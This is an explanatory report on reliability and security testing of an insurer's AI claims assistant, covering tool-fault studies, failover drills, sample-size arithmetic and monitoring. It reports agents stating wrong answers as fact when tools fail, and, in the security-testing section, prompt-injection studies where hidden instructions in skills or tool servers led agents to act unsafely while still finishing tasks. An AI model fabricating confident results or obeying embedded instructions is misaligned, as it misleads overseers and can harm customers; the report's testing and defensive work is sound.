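Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services, and made one of the tools fail. The agents ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V4. Across 2,100 runs, the agents gave a correct answer 45.6% of the time and stated a wrong one as fact 17.3% of the time. In the rest, they reported a problem or gave no result.

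| Fault | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | Problem reported or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Partial data did the most harm because it looked like a normal result. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. An incomplete invoice may therefore do the insurer more harm than a missing one.

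Adding a supervising model and code that compared answers with the tools' output raised the share of correct answers to 56.3% and cut that of confident wrong ones to 10.8%. But such code would still confirm the $32,000 if it added up the same half of the table. The insurer would need an independent fact to check against, such as the number of pages in the customer's original file.

Completion rates can hide this kind of damage. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) ran 1,350 tests with two OpenAI open-weight models in three agent frameworks. Depending on the model and framework, agents finished 95% to 100% of tasks without faults and 88% to 97% with them. But the average quality score, given by another model, fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one, though the data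 could not rule out a modest advantage. The researchers based their mix of faults on problems reported in public software projects, where people mostly report lasting faults, so the test conditions were more severe than typical use.

Repeating an identical fault after a repair shows whether the repair works. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's normal run, replays it with one altered response, and then replays it with the same altered response and a proposed fix. On the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. With out-of-date data, the agent passed only 3 or 4 cases in 10 whatever the fix, because a retry returns the same old data. The insurer's retrieval database could fail the same way by returning last year's policy.

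AgentCheck injects one fault at a time, but real faults can coincide. *MA-Mesh* (2026) includes a "compound chaos" test that, in a single run, stops agents and corrupts both their instructions and the messages between them. The insurer could start with pairs of faults that look plausible from its dependency table, such as an outage at cloud B while company P is slow.

### A failover drill

A failover drill shows whether the backup model can take over the real workload, which a single test request can't show.

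1. The insurer finds out how many requests and tokens cloud B allows its account per minute and per day.
2. It replays a busy hour of past requests, with personal details removed, through the test copy. Halfway through, it blocks company P.
3. It measures the delay before the backup answers, the share of requests that fail, and the share of conversations that continue correctly.
4. It compares the two models' answers to the same claims.
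5. It reconnects company P and checks that the assistant switches back without paying any claim twice.

If the assistant sends 90 requests a minute on a busy morning and cloud B allows 60, a third of the requests will fail. At 300 requests a minute after a storm, four-fifths will fail. Daily limits matter too, because an outage can last more than a day. In Ranganathan and colleagues' study of Microsoft, a quarter of the serious incidents in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49 hours.

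Pandey and Singh (2026) accidentally exceeded a provider's rate limit in *ContinuityBench*. They switched 100 simultaneous simulated conversations to a free Gemini account that accepted 15 requests a minute. Each rejected conversation retried every two seconds, which could add up to 3,000 requests a minute, and their system crashed. They then lengthened the wait after each rejection and added a random delay so that the conversations didn't all retry together.

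That change prevents the crash but adds no capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 100 conversations need more than six minutes to get one answer each, but Pandey and Singh's program gave up after five attempts, which took well under a minute. Their final tests used only Claude as the backup.

Those tests also checked whether the backup could use what the customer had already said. The backup correctly answered 744 of 750 questions about earlier messages when the gateway passed on the whole conversation, and none when it passed on only the latest message. Pandey and Singh, who work for a gateway company, call passing on only the latest message standard in the industry. But they also describe LiteLLM as forwarding the identical request, which would include the earlier messages if the application had sent them. The insurer can check what its own gateway passes on with a few test conversations.

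Another reason to run drills under realistic load is that some bugs show up mainly when many conversations run at once. An early version of Pandey and Singh's test program worked almost perfectly with five simultaneous conversations. With 100, it mixed up the conversations' histories, and the share of correct answers fell to about 28%. At an insurer, the same bug could show one customer's claim to another.

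The insurer can compare the two models' answers by running 500 past claims through the complete assistant twice, once with each model, and having staff grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Only claims that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference between them. Suppose only the backup is wrong on 24 claims and only the primary is wrong on 10. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.4% of the time, so the backup is probably worse. The insurer can then use the 24 claims to decide which kinds should wait for company P or a member of staff.

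### Security tests by an authorised team

The insurer can hire a team to attack the assistant as a criminal would, within agreed limits. A written scope names the components and accounts the team may attack, the dates, the permitted methods, and a person who can stop the test. The team also needs to agree beforehand on what counts as success, so that nobody can explain away an awkward result. For the claims assistant, success could mean any of these:

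- The payments server accepts a payment to an account that isn't in the policy record.
- One test customer sees another's documents.
- An answer reaches a customer without passing the guardrail.

The team should separately record attempts that a later check stopped. If the model requests a false payment and the account check blocks it, the insurer loses no money, but it is relying on a single control.

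Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *AgentS4D*. They hid attacks in 328 office tasks, used only invented or controlled data, and defined the signs of unsafe behaviour before each run. They tested every combination of five models and four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex. Agents behaved unsafely in 68% of the 6,560 runs, and still completed the user's task in 97% of those unsafe runs. Because the attacks were deliberate, these figures don't describe ordinary use, but they show why a team must examine the agent's actions as well as its finished work.

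Zhou and colleagues also found that the same trick, covertly embedding instructions, succeeded 99% of the time through an installed skill but 47% of the time through a tool server. These rates exclude inconclusive runs and safe runs in which the agent may never have encountered the attack. Because success can depend on the route, the insurer's team should try each attack through an invoice, a customer message and a stored policy document before deciding that the assistant resists it.

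Zhou and colleagues ran each case only once per combination, so their results can't show how much an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. If an attack works 10% of the time, a single attempt will miss it nine times out of ten, and testers need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Even 150 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.5%. At that rate, a criminal who could submit 100 invoices would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

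Suppliers' terms restrict what the team can try. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because sending their harmful questions would have broken the providers' terms. Other customers use many of the same services as the insurer, so flooding the guardrail with requests could slow it for all of them, and breaking into the database company's servers could expose their data. Large cloud providers typically let customers attack the machines they rent but forbid attacks that could overload shared services. The insurer needs written permission for any test the terms don't clearly allow.

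If a supplier refuses to allow testing, the team can replace its service with an imitation. For example, a fake document reader could return transcripts containing hidden instructions, to test how the insurer's part of the system handles a compromised supplier. This would not show how easily someone could compromise the real document reader.

Attacks that combine several tools deserve particular attention. *ChainCaps* (2026) tested five leading models on 82 tasks designed to be dangerous only in combination. When each tool had its own access rules, attacks succeeded 25% to 68% of the time, depending on the model.

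### Checking changes before release

The insurer can pin the versions of the gateway and company P's dated model, but not of the guardrail. Pinning a version means that the insurer keeps using it until it chooses to move to another.

Before the insurer adopts a change, it can run a fixed set of past claims through the complete assistant with the old and new versions. The set should include every claim that once caused a serious mistake. How many claims it needs depends on how small a rise in errors the insurer wants to detect. To compare error rates p₁ and p₂ on separate random samples, each version needs about

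n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 2% to 4%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

With 1,140 claims, the insurer would expect about 23 errors from the old version and 46 from the new one. With only 200 claims, it would expect four errors and eight, a gap that chance could easily produce.

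| Rise in error rate | Claims needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 6% | 370 |

Running the same claims through both versions can reduce the number of claims the insurer needs. If the new version repeats all the old version's mistakes and adds some of its own, about 390 claims are enough to detect the rise to 4%. If the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, the insurer still needs about 1,140.

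A fixed test set becomes less useful over time, because engineers adjust the assistant until it passes and customers start asking about things the set doesn't cover. The insurer should regularly add recent claims and keep some hidden from the engineers.

After the fixed test, a gradual rollout sends a small share of real claims to the new version. At 100,000 claims a year, a 5% share is about 14 claims a day. If the new version fails on 30% of claims, the chance of at least one failure on the first day is 99%. Collecting 1,140 claims at about 14 a day takes 12 weeks. A gradual rollout therefore limits the harm from large faults but is poor at detecting small ones.

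To roll back to an old version, the insurer has to keep that version available and practise the switch, and it may have to restore data as well as software. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company whose scheduled update converted its stored documents into vectors with a new embedding model but kept using the old model for users' questions. The system gave fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. Restoring the old application would not have helped unless the company also restored the old document vectors. The insurer also can't return to a model that company P has retired.

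### Monitoring, and why a clean result expires

Faults that produce plausible answers take much longer to notice than crashes. Paul and Nandy studied 150 incidents in compound AI systems. About half involved wrong output that passed every automatic health check. People took an average of 4.2 days to detect these faults, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The gap is very large, although the averages may not be typical because a third of the reports came from a small number of companies.

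To find such faults sooner, the insurer can send the live assistant test claims with known answers. At twenty test claims an hour, a fault that spoiled half of all answers would show up within an hour, but a rise in errors from 2% to 4% would take more than two days to detect, even with a good record of earlier results. Staff should also grade a random sample of real claims, because the test claims may not include the kind that the assistant has started to get wrong. Sudden changes in refusals, payment amounts or the guardrail's blocking rate can give an earlier warning.

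Suppliers' incident reports help the insurer decide whether a problem began with a supplier. *FAILS* (Battaglini-Fischer, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool that collects these reports automatically from the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI and Stability AI. The tool puts the times into a common format and produces 17 kinds of analysis, including the average time between failures, the average time to recover, and how often several of a provider's services fail together. It also has a chatbot that can answer questions about the data. By 10 January 2025, the tool had collected 792 reports, 414 of them from OpenAI and 225 from Anthropic.

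OpenAI's records began two years before Anthropic's, so its higher count doesn't show that it is less reliable. FAILS also can't detect a problem that the provider hasn't noticed or published. At Microsoft, automatic monitoring detected only 74% of the serious incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied. The insurer could adapt FAILS to the status pages of company P, cloud B and its other suppliers, and compare their outages with failures in its own logs. Over several years, those records would also give it a better estimate of how often its two models fail together.

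A clean test result goes out of date quickly when a system has many components. Suppose each of the assistant's eight components changes at random about once every two months. The chance that none has changed is 39% after a week and less than 2% after a month. Not every change matters, but the insurer can't tell which ones do without testing again.

The insurer should therefore record the date, component versions and load with each result, and decide in advance what will trigger a new test. A new model version might require the full set of claims, while the guardrail, which the insurer can't pin to a version, needs a short test every day. A failover drill can go out of date even if no component changes. If cloud B's limit just covered the assistant's busiest hour in March and traffic has since grown by half, a third of requests would fail in an outage at the busiest hour.
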